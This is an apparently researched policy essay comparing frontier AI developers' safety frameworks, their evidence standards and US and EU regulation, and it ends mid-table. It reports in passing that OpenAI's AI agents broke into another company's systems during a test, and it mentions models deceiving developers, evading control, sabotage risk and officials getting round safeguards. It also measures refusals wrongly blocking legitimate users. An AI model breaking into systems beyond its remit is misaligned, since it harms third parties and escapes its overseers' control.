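OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, with warning scores set beforehand. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, may conclude that the model is below the threshold. The group can also ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. OpenAI's framework treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but doesn't specify what happens if the evidence remains inconclusive. Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI applies a rule-out standard, under which it will not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

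Google's framework is closer to a rule-in standard on whether a model is dangerous, because Google treats the risk as acceptable if its assessment indicates that the model has reached no threshold. To allow for error, Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches an actual threshold. Once a model has reached one, Google requires evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It may consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and accept weaker safeguards if such attempts are rare. However, a low count of attempts is weak evidence about the risk from rare or hidden attacks.

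In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a rule-out standard, which required an affirmative case that each model was far enough below its thresholds. Its 2026 policy no longer specifies what happens when the evidence on a biological threshold is unclear. The policy recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for non-novel weapons but does not guarantee it.

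| Developer | Who decides | When outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose | A full review is compulsory if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research, or if the Trust asks for one |
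| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | When OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing and outside testers are available |
| Google | An internal "governance function" | Where Google considers it appropriate |

Under all three frameworks, the company that built a model decides how dangerous it is. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not judge whether the company's conclusions were right. Crossing one of Anthropic's biological thresholds therefore doesn't automatically trigger an outside review of the evidence.

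### How the bars have moved

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company made the largest change of any developer, rewriting the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match the model.

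The rewrite therefore left the filters in place and weakened the promise to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. It responded that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had stated the company might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

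Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The version added in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026, the test has been whether the model can replace a scarce specialist. The two versions are hard to compare exactly because they concern different teams, but replacing an expert is more demanding than helping one. Anthropic said it made the change to match the threshold more closely to the threat it worries about.

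Another revision came just before a decision it affected. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees was unlikely to lead to this. The argument may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting its standard or making it easier to meet.

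Google has mostly made its requirements stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the April 2026 update added a tracked level, which triggers safeguards earlier, and stricter security against insiders and well-funded criminals. OpenAI kept the same thresholds for High and Critical capability from April 2025 until at least September 2026, when it applied them to a model called Astra. But its framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI still had to work out this part of its response, which was the most important.

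### Restrictions adopted in doubt

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 did not settle whether the model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants planned how to acquire such a weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Anthropic considered this result too close to its level of concern to rule out the danger. It released the model to everyone, but with filters on a narrow range of questions about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

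OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had begun preparing for models near this threshold the month before. The preparations included stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). ChatGPT Agent launched with the safeguards that High capability requires, including refusals and monitoring of biology conversations.

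OpenAI chose a rule-out standard, though its written framework did not clearly require one. It later extended this caution to cybersecurity. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company would plan as though new models could pose a high risk.

Both companies may have restricted models that added little danger. The laboratory trial of summer 2025 found no significant benefit to novices on its core tasks, although it could have missed a doubling. But filters on a narrow subject are much less restrictive than withholding a model, so a fairly small chance of helping an attacker could have justified them. Neither company published an estimate of that chance.

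### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI made its decision about Astra in two stages. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had some test results and expert assessments but had not finished evaluating the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

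OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that Astra had met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The evidence included:

- a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks
- a strong result on a new internal test, which OpenAI built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in case Astra had seen the public test's answers in training
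- two previously unknown flaws that Astra found and used during the internal test
- an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and another that gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI had now also applied a rule-in standard, because its testers had seen the model do much of what the threshold describes. The results are less ambiguous than those of the 2025 biology tests, since testers can see whether an attack on a test computer works. But they don't show how many criminals would attempt such attacks, or how often the attacks would succeed against systems that defenders are monitoring.

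OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but hold back its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by defenders in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. The company had also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring were meant to catch some of the rest.

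The framework had called for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It paused some training for two weeks, mainly because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

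OpenAI could say that it acted on suspicion, three weeks before it was sure, and that it delayed work at some commercial cost. However, it developed the safeguards while the model that needed them was waiting for release, then judged for itself whether they were enough. The standard would have been more convincing if it had been written before anyone knew which model would have to meet it.

### A threshold Anthropic judged uncrossed

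In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The model therefore didn't need the wider protections that crossing it would have required, although protections against non-novel weapons still applied. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

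That doubt is reasonable because the novel-weapons threshold is hard to test directly. A developer can test whether a model helps novices with known laboratory tasks by recruiting a few hundred novices and counting their successes. The novel-weapons threshold, however, depends on whether a model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Few of them would be available for a trial, and nobody can safely run the real task from start to finish. Testers therefore have to combine results from separate steps, and success on the whole task may rise suddenly once a model can do the last difficult step. If a model can reliably do nine of a project's ten essential steps but never the tenth, it will always fail the project, but one modest improvement could make it succeed often.

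In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was also becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It responded by writing sabotage risk reports for its most advanced models, even though it believed they were below the threshold. It could treat biology the same way by adding some protections whenever a model comes close to the biology threshold.

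### The cryptography findings

The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 led to restrictions that did not depend on a published threshold. The Anthropic and OpenAI statement mentions no threshold. Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns flaws in particular systems and new attack strategies but does not mention the mathematics behind encryption.

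Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes two sets of findings. Anthropic had already published a paper on theoretical weaknesses in two "post-quantum" algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses were not serious enough for anyone to stop using the algorithms. The companies kept the other findings secret. Those findings affect some encryption in use today, but neither the companies nor the government has said which kinds, or whether the weaknesses break them or only make them somewhat less secure.

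The companies reported the secret findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. According to their statement, the weaknesses have always existed, do not affect the official US post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings, added safeguards against new attacks, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld the exact dates of discovery. Both also moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

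Others were more alarmed. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, which protect most web traffic and online banking, could be at risk. His advice is compatible with the companies' statement, because an attack that is impossible today may become possible before a large bank can replace its systems.

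The government reportedly wanted to go further and restrict the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this work and limit any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. When Faisal wrote on 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. The companies' statement the next day did not mention a pause.

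VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the companies had been in talks since the summer. At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that it is unclear whether every company paused.

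*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing down. She favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies add that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that people trust an encryption system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it.

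The value of a pause depends partly on how much time it would gain. Suppose defenders move 10% of vulnerable systems to new encryption each month. If a pause delays attackers by six months, another 60% of those systems will be safe by the time an attack is possible. If foreign researchers are so close that the pause gains only one month, only another 10% will be safe. Goldwasser's argument suggests that the delay would be short. The government may have classified evidence that it would be long, but outsiders can't assess that evidence.

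Once defenders know that they must replace an old system, research into how to break it completely may help attackers more than defenders. But defenders need to know about weaknesses in the replacement before they move everything to it. A pause on all cryptography research would stop both kinds of work. The evidence supports secrecy about attacks on today's encryption more strongly than a general pause, particularly since secrecy has much smaller downsides and the companies can end it later.

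The case also suggests that developers do not set the standard of evidence alone. The companies consulted officials about disclosure, and VandeHei reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. If that is correct, part of the decision rested on rules and evidence that nobody outside the government and the companies has seen.

### Companies as judges of their own evidence

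A developer that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a product while its rivals keep selling theirs. This gives it a reason to choose easy tests, interpret results favourably, or redefine a threshold. Developers nonetheless restricted Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Astra before the evidence was conclusive.

Developers may have accepted these restrictions because they took the risks seriously, or because most of the restrictions did little harm to their business. A filter on biological weapons affects few paying customers, and calling a model dangerously capable can also advertise it. A company's willingness to add filters is therefore weak evidence that it would be as willing to accept a long halt. The weeks-long delay to Astra is better evidence, but it is a much smaller step than cancelling a model or withholding it for a year.

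The frameworks explicitly let developers take rivals' safeguards into account. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Google may also treat a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk. Anthropic may use a similar argument, but it needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

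Each clause makes sense for one company, since strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another model. But if several companies follow such clauses, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose developer A blocks 99% of dangerous requests, B blocks 95%, and C releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. A and B could each drop to 60% and still be more protective than C. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

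Critics also object that the promises are vague. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it gives too little detail about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework also lets OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group.

Developers have responded by letting more people see the evidence. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic also argues in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, and OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements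 and standards for AI auditors.

These measures make it harder to hide a bad result. They help less when insiders and outsiders interpret a result differently, because the company still makes the final decision. Outside grades have the same limit, since a poor grade may embarrass a company but can't force it to delay a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

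### What refusals cost legitimate users

Safeguards also block people who mean no harm. OpenAI expected the safeguards on Astra to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. They could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but flagged tasks submitted through the API would stop.

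Few measurements of this burden exist. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, includes justified blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a more precise estimate. In it, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version of the filters the company now uses for weapons questions. The filters raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

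Even a low error rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose people send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter refuses 95 of those along with 0.38% of the harmless ones. It will wrongly refuse about 3,800 requests, or about 98% of all those it refuses. The filter may still be worth having if one of the 95 could have led to a catastrophe and most of the 3,800 users lose only a few minutes.

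The average also obscures which users are refused by mistake. If biologists send 1% of the requests and receive half of the mistaken refusals, the filter blocks 19% of their harmless requests. Some will switch to a less restricted model, so the developer will lose customers and the biologists may get worse answers.

The companies mainly use vetted access to avoid blocking legitimate users. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and OpenAI says it will keep adjusting Astra's safeguards and expand access through its Daybreak programmes. This works well for a hospital or a security firm that can prove who it is, but less well for a student, an independent programmer or a small laboratory abroad. Developers could show how much legitimate work is still blocked by publishing how often they refuse legitimate requests in each profession and how many applicants for vetted access they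 turn away.

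## The evidence that laws and courts require of regulators

A developer can restrict its own model on suspicion alone, because it needs nobody's permission. A government agency needs a law that gives it the power to act, and the company it restricts can usually ask a court whether the agency had enough evidence. How much evidence is enough depends heavily on how the legislature worded the law. American judges considered this question in two cases about chemicals whose effects at low doses nobody could prove.

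### Lead in petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Lead is poisonous in high doses, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, paint and dust, so it was very hard to show the effect of exhaust fumes alone. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Manufacturers argued that these words required proof of actual harm.

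In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit split five to four in a case about fuel additives that "endanger" public health under the Clean Air Act. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes unharmed. Section 108 of the same Act applied to pollutants that have an "adverse effect" on health, which the court read as requiring actual harm. That reading made sense because listing a pollutant under section 108 set off a long and costly chain of national and state rules. Congress used "endanger" for fuel additives, so it presumably meant something different.

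The Ethyl Corporation also argued that the harm must at least be probable. The court refused to set a minimum probability, because danger depends on severity as well as likelihood, and "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be enough. It relied on an earlier case about mining waste in Lake Superior. Only an unproved medical theory linked the waste to cancer, but the judges still ordered the company to stop dumping it within a reasonable time.

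Ethyl wanted the agency to show that lead from exhausts was dangerous without counting the lead people got from other sources. Wright compared this to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill adds when someone has already swallowed fourteen. The same argument could come up over AI, where small increases from successive models can add up.

The D.C. Circuit ruled out "hunches or wild guesses", but let the EPA draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections if it explained those conclusions rationally. In 1977 Congress changed the law to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, a phrase that closely resembles the later test for dual-use research.

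### Benzene at work

Four years after *Ethyl*, another law led to a different result in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts or below. One company study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, but all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals.

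OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was a rule-out standard. The agency assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) new limit on workplace benzene exposure by five votes to four. The law defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since few people consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before it could regulate, and it had not done so.

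Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". Only three of the nine justices signed that part of the opinion. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk but did not join that part, and Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit for other reasons. OSHA and later courts have still treated the finding of significant risk as required.

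Stevens wrote that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of water would clearly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-1,000 chance from breathing petrol vapour. OSHA did not have to wait for deaths before acting. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it could keep testing workers exposed to levels below the limit in case it had set the limit too high.

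Both courts allowed agencies to act before anyone had proved harm. In *Ethyl*, the EPA had found a significant risk, and the judges asked only whether that finding was rational. In the benzene case, OSHA had tried to avoid making such a finding by requiring industry to prove safety. Stevens noted that Congress had put that burden on industry in some other toxic-substance laws, but not in the one OSHA was enforcing.

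If his test were applied to AI misuse, it would be unclear what must be more likely than not. Suppose an agency is 60% sure that a model creates a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a major attack, and otherwise thinks it harmless. If one in 1,000 counts as significant, the agency has met its burden, although the overall chance of an attack is only 0.06%. Now suppose it is 30% sure that another model creates a 5% yearly chance, and otherwise thinks that model harmless. The overall chance is 1.5%, which is 25 times as high, but the agency seems to fail because the model is probably harmless. The agency could reply that a 1.5% chance is itself a significant risk. The benzene opinion doesn't settle whether to use the overall chance. *Ethyl* is more consistent with using it, because it lets severity make up for a low probability.

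Judges would also defer less to a modern agency's reading of an unclear law. The court in *Ethyl* gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a law means, although they still defer to agencies on many questions of fact. If Congress wants an AI regulator to act on uncertain evidence, Congress would be wise to say so in the law.

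### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the dangers of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". As in product liability, nobody needs to have misused the system already. The definition neither mentions nor excludes crime, and some crimes are easy to foresee. National authorities can order the provider to fix or withdraw a system that turns out to present a risk to health or safety, even if it complies with the Act.

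These duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

The general-purpose rules matter more for the kinds of misuse that developers test for. They impose extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk from highly capable models that could have a large effect on the EU. "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety or security can qualify. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that thinks its model is an exception must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The developer therefore bears the burden of proof on this point, much as OSHA tried to make the benzene industry do without a law authorizing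 it.

Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Developers who sign it promise to set an acceptable level of risk in advance and to go ahead only if they conclude that the model meets it. They must consider chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. In a paper on AI agents, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it.

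Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to use its powers under the Act to restrict models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request that the developer reduce the risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

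"Serious and substantiated concern" is closer to the standard in *Ethyl* than to the one in the benzene case, because a concern can be well supported without being more likely than not to be correct. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on how much support it needs. The restriction powers also suit a model already on the market better than one still in the laboratory, so the Commission might have to allow a release and then try to reverse it, which would not work if the weights had been published.

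### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

California came close to adopting a direct restriction in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general could have taken violators to court.

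Like product liability, the "unreasonable risk" standard would have required a judgement about precautions as well as the probability of harm. But it would have applied before anyone was hurt, so a developer's own test results could have shown that a release was illegal.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He mainly objected that it singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

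The last objection is about the evidence for passing a law, which is different from the evidence for restricting one model under it. A legislature could have excellent evidence about where AI is heading and still write a vague test for individual releases. It could also write a precise test with little idea whether the models it covers are the dangerous ones. Newsom's complaint was closer to this second problem.

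Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes it as "much narrower" than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a model. The law doesn't specify which tests they must run or what result is too dangerous.

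A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
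- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers weapons better than hacking. It includes using a model to design a nerve agent, but it apparently excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model, because that counts as human oversight, even if the damage is the same.

The definition also excludes information that people can get in a substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available, so the baseline for comparison doesn't change with each model release.

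The state has no power under the law to block a release. It can only seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks the rules, for example by ignoring its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the full duties. A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York's amended act

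New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

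New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. But neither state can now stop a release by showing that a developer's tests found an unreasonable risk.

### What developers must report

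These laws also decide what evidence a regulator will have the next time it considers a restriction.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems, once the rules apply | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay". Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
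| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

Before the bill passed, legislators narrowed California's reporting duty by limiting several kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer, which is not misuse. A developer whose filter blocks a serious attempt to build a weapon doesn't have to report the attempt. California's rules on misuse therefore require reports of what the OECD calls incidents, but not of what it calls hazards.

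Suppose a criminal group steals a copy of a model's weights to use later. Under the EU code, the developer should tell the Commission's AI Office within five days. In California, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then the group may have used the model for months.

California requires developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of models used inside the company. The summaries are confidential. From 2027 the state must also publish a yearly report on incidents, with the details combined and names removed. Outsiders will learn how many incidents there were but may not be able to tell which model or safeguard was involved.

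### The 2024 decision on open weights

President Joe Biden had asked the US Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, assess it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

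The NTIA treated both conclusions as unproved, but its advice left the weights unrestricted in the meantime, which in practice was a rule-in standard. This approach was reasonable if the models of 2024 added little danger, and monitoring them could help officials decide about later models. But it could do nothing about models already published, so it depended on the government noticing a warning sign before a developer released the dangerous weights. That would require access to pre-release tests.

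The report no longer guides policy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights.

### Federal policy in late 2026

Current federal policy gives officials early access to some AI models but, by its own terms, no power to license releases. In the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump wrote that the country refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. A summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*,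 says the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for AI models.

The evidence behind these assessments is mostly secret. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models the process would cover. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the voluntary framework was later completed. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, advocates of AI regulation urged Trump on 9 September 2026 to publish it. Unless he does, outsiders can't tell what result would lead officials to ask for a delay, or whether officials treat all companies alike.

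Three weeks after that letter, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do, including any risks involving cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
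- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. It had no deadlines at first, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date too, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

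As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments also do not specify how bad an audit's results would have to be for a company to hold back a model. The accord may produce useful evidence, but it lets the companies decide what to do with that evidence.

State laws could also lose some of their force. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* connects the June order to one from December 2025 that also aimed to override state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the duties in California's and New York's laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

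### A federal restriction without a licensing law

Ten days after the June order disclaimed any licensing power, the government stopped a release anyway by imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both models on Tuesday 9 June, and that Friday it received a directive against foreign access to them. In *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the company responded by disabling them for all customers, so Americans lost access too.

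The public evidence for the US decision to block foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was thin. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). *US blocks Anthropic AI exports over security fears* (Pakistan Today, 2026) reports fears that foreign military intelligence services could use the models, and doubts about the order's legal basis. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports the company's statement that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction when the government raised its concerns.

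US export rules allow the Commerce Department to require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence service. The department doesn't need proof that this has happened or probably will. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review that OSHA and the EPA face. OSHA, for example, had to defend its evidence before the Supreme Court when it wanted to limit benzene. A company can still claim that an export decision violates the Constitution, but officials who restrict a model's export may never have to show a judge their evidence.

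### Where test results could stop a release

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model makes novices five times as likely to complete the hardest steps in building a biological weapon. Nobody has misused the model, and the developer wants to release it with weak safeguards.

| Where | What the developer must do | Could the government stop the model on this evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce the risk | Yes. The Commission can request restriction or withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses, though its power before a first release is less clear |
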